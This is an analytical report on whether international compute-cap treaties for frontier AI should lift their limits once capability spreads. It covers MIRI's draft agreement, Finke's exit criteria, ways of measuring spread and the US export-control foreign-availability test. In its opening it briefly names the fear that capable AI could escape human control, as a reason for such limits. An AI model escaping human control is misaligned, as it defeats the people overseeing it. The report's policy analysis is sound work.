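# Measuring the international spread of frontier AI capability as a treaty trigger

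## Limits on frontier AI and the proposal to lift them once capability has spread

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit the development of these models, mostly because they fear that more capable successors could help people build biological weapons, set off conflicts between states, or escape human control. They usually propose a compute cap, which is a treaty limit on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. Caps hold back useful AI as well as dangerous AI, so most people who propose them expect them to end at some point.

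What should end the limits is much less settled. A lifting condition is a clause that relaxes or ends an agreement's limits once a stated event occurs. In a diffusion condition, that event is the spread of a stated AI capability to a stated number or kind of holders. The rationale is that a cap loses its point once many states can do what it was supposed to keep rare.

No states have signed a compute cap, so the terms of one can be found only in drafts. Nautilus's *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI by regulation. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks recorded the agreement, and Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist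 regulation" of the technology. The companies have moved a little further. Anthropic postponed the next large training run for its flagship model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, as UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### What a compute cap is

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP) and written as a power of ten. 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations.

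*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a literature review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, found that most proposals for international limits rest on training compute. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them, though this is only an observed regularity. Compute also comes from physical chips, which inspectors can count and which have a concentrated supply chain. The thresholds that the review collected from treaty proposals run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests little agreement on where danger begins.

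*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the most detailed drafts. MIRI is an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to end in catastrophe if anyone builds it with present methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, use only approved techniques, accept monitoring, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. The draft also sets a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a finished model, and applies it to every model that already exists when the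 agreement takes effect.

The drafters measure computing hardware in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs 990 trillion operations a second at the precision they count in. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running continuously, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in a week and 10^24 in two years. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The ban also starts below the level developers had already reached, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

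Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy for capability. The proxy becomes less accurate over time because, on the estimate they cite, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. If that rate held, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP on the day of signing would take less than 10^24 a little over four years later, and any state could reach it without breaking the cap. On this arithmetic, today's capabilities would still spread, on a roughly predictable schedule, under a treaty that capped compute but did not restrict research. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well.

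Other proposals limit different things. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies spend no more than about 15 percent of their compute on research that makes models more capable, and estimates that this would gain a year. A group of academics wants to halt production of any chips that can train new models. Members of the group wrote in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

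### How the drafters expect limits to end

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they leave the details open to debate. One ground they suggest for lifting the restrictions is a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend) that has been solving problems for years. Another is a consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work. They also list strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI cautiously. World leaders might add progress on unemployment or the concentration of power.

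The draft has no end date, and only the Executive Council can amend it, by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could keep the cap in place even after every suggested ground for lifting it had been met. A state may leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then pursues superintelligence, the remaining parties may sabotage or even strike its facilities. The grounds for lifting the limits do not include the spread of capability. Instead, the demand for strong proliferation controls makes the end of the limits depend on capability staying where the parties can monitor it.

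*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a workshop paper by the ETH Zürich researcher Lennart Finke, examines exits from such agreements. It assumes that the NATO members and China have signed a compute cap and that a few states with weaker but real AI programmes have stayed out. Finke first looked for precedents in existing treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and the Paris Agreement. None of the surveyed treaties had specific criteria that would void it entirely. Instead, they set durations, extensions and rules for withdrawal. A clause lifting the limits once capability has spread would therefore have no precedent in this group, although American lawmakers once wrote a similar provision into domestic law, for lifting export controls on goods already available abroad.

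Finke judges a lifting condition on four criteria. Accuracy asks whether the condition comes true when the risks have really been dealt with, even if interested parties are trying to trip it or block it. Verifiability asks whether everybody can tell, on evidence they all trust, that it has come true. Preservation of sovereignty asks whether a state keeps a plausible way out if its own view of AI changes, and precedent asks whether something similar has worked before. Finke would weight accuracy most, then sovereignty, then verifiability, with precedent last. The grades for seven types of condition are qualitative judgements by one author:

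| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A period without harmful AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No lifting condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
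| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Terms to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness here means safety research together with society's ability to absorb the shocks that AI may bring. It is the only type with a high grade for accuracy, and Finke concedes that nobody yet knows how best to determine when there has been enough of it. (The grades are not entirely stable, either. Finke's text calls the precedent for having no lifting condition low, where the table has medium.)

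The recommendation is to defer setting the conditions for relaxing the agreement. The agreement should run for five years, during which a new organisation should propose these conditions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society. If the parties cannot agree on them by the end of that period, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A state may withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

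Finke treats the spread of capability only as a reason for a state to leave the agreement, not as one of the seven types. In the scenario, a laggard outside the agreement buys enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build. Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the signatories have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

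In Finke's scheme, each state judges for itself whether the event most likely to unravel the agreement has occurred, under a clause that Finke grades low for both accuracy and verifiability. A diffusion condition would instead rely on a shared measurement of the same event, so the cap would change for every state at once.

### The case for a diffusion condition

Neither Scher and colleagues nor Finke argue for lifting limits on the ground of spread. An advocate could argue as follows.

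The argument for lifting a cap has three premises. The first, which hardly anybody denies, is that signatories forgo products and research every year the cap is in force. The second is that the cap keeps a dangerous capability scarce, so there are few actors to watch and few who can misuse it. The third is that the capability is no longer scarce once enough actors beyond the treaty's reach hold it. The conclusion is that the cap then achieves little, so the signatories should lift it.

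OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to its own safety rules. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the company updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. 80,000 Hours cites the clause as evidence that voluntary restraint breaks down under competition. The same worry applies to states, because a treaty whose limits lift after one defection lasts only as long as the least cooperative state holds back.

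Another argument for lifting the limits is fairness. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2025. Under the draft, the owners of these models could go on using them, while a state that had none could not train one. Countries also start from very unequal positions. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. A state that is behind may accept limits that keep it there in order to avoid a common danger. Once the limits no longer hold back that danger, their only remaining effect is to keep the state behind, and it has a fair complaint.

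Governments already suspect one another of this. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Commerce Department tightened its limits on chips for China that same week. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groupings (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Both remarks concern chip controls and alliances that the United States arranged without China. A cap that binds both countries alike is different, so the remarks make it likely that a lagging state would raise the complaint, but they don't establish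 whether it would be right.

Finke expects states to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out. A written rule for lifting the limits once capability has spread might bring in states that would otherwise refuse and keep nervous members from leaving early.

### The case that spread makes limits more necessary

Opponents see the danger differently. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft opens by claiming that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, building such an AI is itself dangerous, and every additional developer adds to the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer working beyond the cap has an independent 1 percent risk of causing a disaster in a given year. The risk of at least one disaster that year is then about 2 percent with two developers and 9.6 percent with ten.

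Scher and colleagues accept that others would catch up. They think that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if only the United States paused, and that the next actor would catch up in a couple of years if the United States and China made a pact without global enforcement. They conclude that the limits must apply to everyone. They also expect this to get harder with delay, because AI chips will be in more places and some governments may build secret facilities.

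Some things do become impossible for a treaty to control once capability spreads. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and no government can recall them after release. Scher and colleagues give up on preventing the use of such models, but they propose a ceiling on post-training to stop people from developing them much further. They therefore still see a use for limits after a capability has spread beyond recall.

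Limits on the leading country's AI may also slow the countries behind it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and could steal algorithms or whole models. Weaker American models would leave them less to learn from and less to steal. The paper makes this argument as part of a tentative case for domestic regulation and does not estimate the size of the effect. If the argument is right, lifting a cap because other countries had caught up would also speed up their further progress.

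History does not settle whether limits should be lifted once a capability has spread. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the NPT came into force, yet some 190 states remain in the treaty. The Security Council put sanctions on North Korea, and other governments did not treat its bomb as a reason to lift the limits for everyone. By contrast, a threat from third parties led the United States to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. When President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal in 2001, he argued that the treaty got in the way of protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

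The two treaties seem to differ in what they limit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, which gain value as more states acquire missiles, whereas the NPT limits the weapon itself. Bessent's remark treats more capable American AI as a defence, which would make a cap resemble the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Scher and colleagues answer that some AI-enabled attacks, such as biological ones, may be cheap to mount and infeasible to defend against, and that even where defence eventually wins, a dangerous period will come first.

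The two sides can agree that a cap is a burden, that capability spreads anyway, and even that freezing the current ranking is unfair. They disagree about whether a limit achieves little once it no longer keeps a capability scarce. That is true if the cap is meant to keep an existing capability in few hands, but not if it is meant to stop anyone from reaching a level that nobody has reached yet, because the spread of the present level leaves that purpose intact and adds to the number of people who might attempt the next one. MIRI's draft plainly has the second purpose, so a diffusion condition would defeat it. The condition makes more sense in a treaty whose parties say that they are restricting access to a particular capability, or that they want insurance against outsiders.

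The fairness complaint remains either way, but lifting the cap is only one remedy for it. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to MIRI's draft, keeps the same thresholds and unlimited duration. It replaces the council that starts with the United States and China with a conference in which every party has one vote and a 15-member council. The parties elect ten of the council's members with regard to geography. A latecomer would still be unable to train a large model, but it would have some say over how long the cap lasted.

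### Three tests for a measure of spread

Drafters of a treaty that lifts its limits once frontier AI capability has spread have to decide what must spread, to whom, and how to tell when it has. They could wait until models from several countries score about as well as the leading model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They could also track how good the best open-weight models have become, estimate training compute and its cost, or count the states that can carry out a training run of a given size.

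A measure resists manipulation to the extent that its reading is hard to change without changing the fact it measures. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy a lifting condition whatever its drafters intended, and others to try to keep the limits in place. A developer that wants the cap lifted can train a model on a benchmark's own tasks, which raises its score with little change in its general ability. A state that profits from the cap can hide its best model. A developer could also meet the condition by publishing the parameters of a strong model. The reading would then be correct, but one actor's decision would have ended the cap.

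A measure is observable from outside if a party can take it without help from the state or company being measured. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and offers at most access through a service, so outsiders depend on what it lets them see. Training compute is often even harder to observe. When Scher and colleagues charted notable models by training compute, they had confident estimates for only some of them, because developers publish so little.

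A measure is difficult to dispute if a state that dislikes the result has little room to reject it in good faith. In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which Scher and colleagues cite as an example of a number preventing disputes over wording. Phrases such as the NPT's "extraordinary events" are much easier to dispute, and many states still refuse to recognise North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty. Finke treats observability and difficulty of dispute together, as verifiability, but a measure can do well on one and badly on the other. Two laboratories can download the same open-weight model, run the same benchmark and get different scores, because, as Scholefield and colleagues note, changes to the prompts alone can shift a model's results significantly.

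## What has to have spread, to whom, and measured against what

Drafters cannot apply these tests until they have settled what they want to measure. "AI has spread to Kenya" could mean that many Kenyans use it, or that Kenya could train a frontier model of its own. A treaty that left the word undefined would invite each party to pick the reading that suited it. At least four readings are possible:

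- Use: people in the state use AI products.
- Access: people in the state can get the service of a capable model from a provider abroad.
- Possession: somebody in the state has the parameters of a capable model and enough chips to run it, so no foreigner can switch it off.
- Building: developers in the state could train such a model without another state's help.

A state that can build a model can also possess one, and a state that possesses one can offer it to its residents. Use does not follow from access, because it depends on what residents do with the models they can get.

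The kind of spread a treaty should measure depends on why its parties capped training. If they feared misuse, possession of models matters most, because a provider can cut off a customer, but nobody can cut off a person who runs a model on their own chips. If they wanted to guard against being overtaken, they should track who can build the models. A state that objects to missing out on the benefits of AI might be content with access to them.

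### Why high use says little about building

The best-documented figures on "AI diffusion" measure how many people use AI. In *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), Microsoft defines diffusion as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It estimates this share using anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

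The ranking of countries by AI adoption differs greatly from a ranking of AI developers. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* placed the United Arab Emirates first in the second half of 2025, at 64.0 percent. It placed the United States 24th, at 28.3 percent, although it described the country as the leader in both AI infrastructure and frontier models. China, whose models are the closest to the American ones, was at the world average of 16.3 percent. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* reported that by the second quarter of 2026 the Emirates had reached 73.3 percent and the United States 33.0 percent, which put the United States 21st.

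Microsoft explains the Emirati lead mostly by early public policy. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and put the technology into public services, and about 67 percent of its residents trust AI, compared with 32 percent of Americans. None of this requires training a model. South Korea's share rose from 25.9 to 30.7 percent within 2025. Microsoft attributes the rise to government policy, the better Korean of newer models from the American company OpenAI, and a craze for using OpenAI's ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio.

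Microsoft distinguishes between using AI and building it. *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), which introduced the company's first report on the subject, announced separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and diffusion. The report itself also sorted participants into frontier builders, infrastructure builders and users, according to Help Net Security's *The next tech divide is written in AI diffusion*. Negotiators could borrow the word "diffusion" from the index of use and wrongly assume that it also covers frontier models and infrastructure.

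AI use would make a poor trigger. Microsoft publishes the dataset behind its report but not the usage records from which it derives the estimates, and a government could raise its country's figure by handing out subscriptions. The estimates are also coarse where data are scarce. Twelve West African countries, including Nigeria and Guinea-Bissau, have the same figures as one another in both halves of 2025, which suggests that Microsoft estimated a single value for the region.

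### Fixed and moving reference levels

The reference level is the capability that trailing states have to match. Drafters can fix it, for example at the best model's score on the day of signing, or let it move with the best model in existence. A trailing model reaches parity when it scores no more than an agreed margin below the reference level. The lag is the number of months between the first model to reach a given level and the first model from the trailing group to reach it.

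Whether a trigger is measured against a fixed capability level or against the newest American model can determine whether it is ever met. Finke assumes that American models stay about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that held and no treaty intervened, China would match each American model about seven months after its release but would never match the newest one. A trigger fixed at the level of today's best American model would be met within the year, while one that required China to come within a narrow margin of the newest model would never be met.

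A cap complicates this because it changes how fast the leader advances. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state's largest training run takes 10^26 FLOP and the follower's takes 10^25, and that without a treaty both would quadruple that compute each year. Suppose also that both use the same methods, and that better methods make each operation worth three times as much every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by the quality of the methods, then grows twelvefold a year in both states. The follower's effective compute stays at a tenth of the leader's, which is a lag of about 11 months at that growth rate.

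Now suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP. The leader cannot add compute, so its models improve only through better methods. The follower, still below the cap, keeps quadrupling its compute. After about 20 months it also trains with 10^26 FLOP and has caught up with the leader.

The follower is then exactly where it would have been without the treaty, and the whole change comes from the leader having a tenth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. A condition that waits for parity with the best current model is therefore circular, because the cap helps to bring about the event that lifts it. Parity would show the parties that the cap has held the leader back, but not whether the capability would have spread anyway. A leader that wanted to get rid of the cap could also bring the date forward by withholding its best model, since that lowers the level the others must match.

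The objection is weaker if the follower never signed the treaty. Once the outsider in Finke's scenario has its chips, it is on "roughly equal footing" with the leading signatories. They really have lost their lead, and a treaty meant partly as insurance should respond even though their own restraint contributed to the loss. But an outsider has a motive to hide its progress, because it benefits from a cap that holds back only its rivals.

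The reverse happens when the cap is low enough to bind everybody. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, which both states in the example have already exceeded, the best model would still be one the leader had trained before the cap. If methods kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match that model after about 50 months. If restrictions on research cut the improvement to 1.3-fold a year, it would take more than 17 years, and if they stopped improvement altogether, it would never match. The more effectively the treaty restricted research, the later it would end.

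The two ways of expressing the gap also give different results here. The difference in scores stays constant while everyone is frozen, but the lag grows by a month every month because the follower still has not reached the leader's level. Under a clause written in months, the follower would appear to fall further behind even though neither state had moved.

Much depends on whether models from before the treaty count. If the drafters excluded them, both states' new models would start at the same cap with the same methods, and the condition could be met almost as soon as the treaty took effect.

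The table shows how long the follower takes to reach each kind of reference level in the example, counting old models and allowing no margin.

| Situation | Matches the best current model | Matches the best model at signing |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Never | 11 months |
| Cap at 10^26 FLOP | 20 months | 11 months |
| Cap at 10^24 FLOP, methods improve threefold a year | 50 months | 50 months |
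| Cap at 10^24 FLOP, methods stand still | Never | Never |

A fixed level avoids the circularity. The follower needs 11 months to match the model that was best at signing, whether or not a cap of 10^26 FLOP holds the leader back, and the leader cannot change the target afterwards by slowing down or hiding a model. Fixing the level does not help under the lower cap, because the best model has stopped improving.

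A fixed level, however, becomes outdated as methods improve. If they kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the capability that took 10^26 FLOP at signing would take about 4 × 10^23 five years later. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep in an undeclared facility, could do that much arithmetic in about ten months. The old capability would almost certainly spread, but its spread would provide little information about the models that governments feared by then.

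The parties could also predict roughly when a fixed capability would spread, so the condition would become a time limit with an uncertain date. Finke objects to time limits partly because developers who expect a cap to expire can spend the preceding years preparing to build faster. A company that could forecast the spread would have the same opportunity.

A further problem arises when the states that catch up are themselves bound by the cap. If they reach the fixed level under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the cap did not keep that capability from them, and lifting it would only let them exceed that level. Under the assumptions above, they would reach it after about 50 months. Raising the cap to 10^26 FLOP at that point would permit models that would have taken 10^28 FLOP to train on the day of signing.

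Drafters could limit the ageing by resetting the level every few years, but the parties would have to agree on each new level, and a state that liked the cap could block the change. They could instead define the level as a particular dangerous ability. Finke suggests some candidates, though as things a treaty might restrict directly rather than as triggers: AI that can replicate itself without human help, do a large fraction of today's cognitive work, or carry out cyber attacks at a certain level. Such an ability stays relevant for longer than a score does. According to Finke, though, nobody has yet specified such levels in a way that would withstand attempts to get round them.

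### Who has to hold it

The simplest way for a treaty to define who must have the capability is to require a certain number of states to have it. If the number were five, the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel could meet it, though they have less than a quarter of the world's people. Because each state counts the same, an alliance could also reach the number by sharing a model among its smaller members.

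Measuring spread by share of world population gives populous states more weight. India and China each have about 1.4 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, so together they would meet a threshold of one third. A threshold of one half would not be met even if the United States, China, India and the whole European Union had the capability, because they hold about 45 percent of the world's people. The higher threshold would give poorer countries more say over when the cap ended, and would also make the cap last much longer.

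The clause would have to specify whether it counts people who use AI or people who live in a state that possesses or can build it. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports that, by Microsoft's measure, 18.8 percent of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. A loosely worded threshold of 15 percent would already have been met, without any new state having learned to train a model.

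Counting only states outside the agreement suits a treaty whose parties want insurance. The signatories' own capabilities do not matter, since the cap binds them. The trigger could be as low as one state, as in Finke's scenario. The count would fall whenever a state with the capability joined the treaty, which is sensible because the cap would then bind that state too. But a member that wanted the limits gone could quietly help a friendly outsider gain the capability.

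General treaty law may already cover some cases of spread. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances to leave a treaty if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Finke thinks the rule would likely apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories. Writing a diffusion condition into the treaty would probably weaken that argument, because it would be evidence that the parties had foreseen the spread. A state that accepted such a condition might therefore give up a vague right for a precise one, so it should check that the condition covers the event it fears.

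The broadest choice is to count spread to anyone, including companies, criminals and private individuals. This suits a cap meant to prevent misuse, since a terrorist group with a dangerous model is a threat whether or not any state has one. But it is also the choice most sensitive to a single developer's decision to publish a model's parameters.

### Five hard cases

Building "without another state's help" needs a definition before anyone can sort cases by it. Taken literally, it excludes every state, because even American laboratories train on chips made in Taiwan. A more workable test is whether a foreign government or company could stop the state's next training run by withdrawing its consent. Under this test, imported chips that the state has already bought and installed don't disqualify it, at least until they wear out.

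The table leaves out use, because none of the five arrangements counts as use until enough residents take up the product.

| What the state does | Access | Possession | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a downloaded foreign model | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Fine-tunes that model | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Hosts a foreign company's data centre | Usually counts | Does not count | Does not count |
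| Trains on chips rented abroad | Counts | Counts once it brings the model home | Does not count |
| Joins a regional consortium that trains a model | Counts | Counts if it gets a copy | Counts for the group, not for each member |

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone adapt and build on them, and it also offers a free chatbot. A Cuban who uses the chatbot has access to a Chinese service, whereas a Cuban university that downloads and runs the parameters possesses the model. Microsoft found some of DeepSeek's strongest adoption in Cuba and Belarus, where American services face restrictions or foreign technology is hard to get. Overall AI use was only 6.1 percent in Cuba and 8.4 percent in Belarus, so neither country would meet a test based on high use. Under a test based on possession, the number of states counted could rise from one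 to dozens within days of a release, with no change in who could train the next model.

Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, gives the state a model that nobody else has, and the state may claim to have built it. Compute is one way to check that claim. The 10^23 FLOP of post-training that MIRI's draft allows is about 3 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A clause could require the state's own developers to have done at least half of the training computation. That rule would exclude fine-tuned models but would count a new model distilled from a stronger foreign one, because its developers did all the computation even though they relied on somebody else's discoveries.

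The wording matters most when a state hosts a foreign company's data centre. The chips are on the state's territory, but the company decides what runs on them and may keep the model's parameters encrypted. The host does not possess the model and cannot build it, and its residents can use it only on the company's terms. A clause that counted chips by location would still list the host among the states able to train such a model. That might not be entirely wrong, because the host could seize the building in a crisis. Drafters would have to decide whether a state already has a capability that it could take by force.

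A state that rents chips abroad presents the opposite difficulty. Its engineers may be able to train a frontier model, but the company that owns the chips can end the lease. Counting by territory would credit the training run to the country where the chips are located, while counting by ownership would credit it to the owner's home country. Only a rule based on who directs the training would credit the state whose engineers did the work. Once the run is over, that state can take the parameters home and possess the model permanently, if it has enough chips there to run it. The owner's location also matters to a test that counts outsiders, because if the owner is in a signatory state, the cap applies to its chips and the renting state cannot exceed it, whatever its own government has signed.

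Suppose ten states form a consortium, pooling money, chips and engineers to train one model, and each takes a copy. A count of states that possess such a model rises by ten, although the world has gained only one model. A count of states that can build one could rise by ten, by one or by none, since perhaps no member could have built it alone. Counting the consortium as one builder seems the most defensible, because its members have shown only that they can build the model together. It also removes the temptation to recruit small partners just to reach the treaty's threshold. A population test mostly avoids the problem, since a small partner adds few people.

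The same question would arise for the globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues suggest as one reason to end the limits they propose. If every member received a copy of the project's model, the number of possessors would immediately rise to the number of members, even though the project was meant to keep development in one place.

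## The American foreign-availability test for export controls

The United States has had a domestic version of a diffusion condition since 1977. From 1949, it and its allies restricted sales of commercial goods with military uses to the Soviet bloc, coordinating through an informal body called CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. In 1977 Congress told the President to stop controlling goods that the bloc could freely get from other countries, unless national security required the control. In law, foreign availability means a finding that a buyer can get a controlled item abroad in comparable quality and sufficient quantity. Once the other side has the goods anyway, the control mostly hurts the exporters who obey it, and the case for lifting a compute cap rests on similar reasoning.

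The procedure is in Part 768 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. It belongs to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, and applies to goods, software and technology that the United States controls for national security reasons. The text in force in June 2026 still lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, now NATO members, as "controlled countries", and still provides for review by CoCom, which closed in 1994. Its legal basis is also out of date. *Digitizing Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Congress replaced the "long-expired" Export Administration Act in 2018. Part 768 is therefore more useful to treaty drafters as a detailed definition than as a guide to current practice.

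### The four criteria

The Secretary of Commerce can find foreign availability only if an item meets all four criteria.

| Criterion | Definition | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, exhibits at trade fairs |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Names of foreign makers, lists of components and their origins |
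| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the American control ineffective | Serial production, foreign stocks, spare factory capacity |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics on the US control list and is alike in key respects | A sample, manuals, a comparison by an independent laboratory |

Officials judge whether the foreign supply is large enough by the purpose of the control. For a controlled country, the supply is sufficient when it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. A few foreign machines would therefore not justify lifting the control on an item that an army needs by the thousand.

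Quality covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, plus any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control. A foreign machine that matched the American one in everything except the feature that prompted the control would therefore fail. Part 768 also has a looser standard, "similar quality", for deciding which items qualify for faster licensing to friendly countries, which requires only that the two items be substantially alike. The drafters thus allowed a wider margin where a mistake would do less harm, and a treaty could do the same when defining parity.

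The evidence is mostly ordinary commercial material, such as catalogues, advertisements, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness accounts. The Bureau warns that one piece is rarely enough and usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. Evidence that a country has not been trying to buy an item in the West counts towards the sufficient-quantity criterion, presumably because a country with enough has no reason to buy more. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that a state had stopped smuggling chips or copying foreign models, though a state might also stop because it had given up.

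### Claims, deadlines and the override

Any party may file a claim of foreign availability. If the Bureau refuses a company a licence, the company has 90 days to argue that the refusal is pointless because the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. Technical advisory committees, which advise the government on particular classes of goods, may certify that an item is available to controlled countries. The Secretary may also open an assessment without a claim.

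When a company files a claim, the Secretary must decide within four months of the start of the assessment, and must inform the claimant and send a notice for publication within five months. A committee's certification has a 90-day deadline, and an assessment that the Secretary opens has none. The assessment of a company's claim starts only once the Bureau decides it has enough evidence to suggest that foreign availability may exist. Time spent reaching that decision does not count, so an office that wanted to delay could do so before the assessment formally began.

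If the Secretary finds that a foreign source exists, the government removes the licence requirement for the item and for similar but less capable ones. The Bureau may reconsider if the foreign supply later ends. A company could try to game the test by asking for one licence after another until its own shipments added up to a sufficient quantity, so Part 768 bars the Secretary from approving a licence that would itself make the control ineffective.

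The President can keep a control in spite of the finding by using what Part 768 calls a National Security Override, and nobody can appeal that decision. The government must then publish its reasons and an estimate of the economic cost, and negotiate with the supplying countries to end the supply. The override lasts six months. The President can extend it by up to twelve more, but only by certifying to Congress that the talks are progressing. If the foreign supply remains when the talks end, the Bureau must remove the licence requirement.

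### What happened to the first claims

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *Export Controls* (1988). The law and Commerce's regulations provided for decisions within 90 days. The nine assessments that Commerce had finished by July 1987 took 16 months on average, ranging from 6 to 28. Another 26 were still open, one after 47 months.

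Commerce freed goods because of foreign availability in only two of the nine cases. The goods were automatic wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers, and a type of infrared laser detector. In three other cases Commerce decided that the existing rules had not required a licence, and in the remaining four it found no foreign availability. Company officials told the auditors that industry would not use the programme actively unless it freed more goods.

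Commerce took a median of seven months to gather evidence and draft a foreign-availability assessment, and in one case 28 months. Its analysts needed proprietary information from manufacturers in other countries, and the office had only 19 staff in May 1987. Commerce had to consult the Defense Department, which had its own evidence, but neither department fully shared its evidence with the other. Commerce offered to let Defense read the files at Commerce's offices. Defense replied that it lacked the staff to do so and wanted photocopies, but Commerce declined to copy whole files.

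The other cause of the delays was Commerce's reluctance to publish a finding that Defense opposed. The law required Commerce only to consult Defense, and Commerce believed it could decide alone. Commerce denied being reluctant, but GAO thought the delays showed that it was. Ten assessments had stalled after Defense replied, and in all ten Commerce had found in its draft that the item was available abroad. One had been stalled for more than three years and two others for more than two.

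Commerce officials said that Defense often disputed findings of foreign availability but had never opposed a finding that there was none. Defense therefore came close to having a veto over findings of availability, although it had no legal one. In June 1987 the White House told Commerce that the President would not override its findings on three products, including wire bonders, which attach wires to chips. Even after that, Commerce did not free any wire bonders for sale to Western countries until December, after Defense had produced new information that it said disproved the finding.

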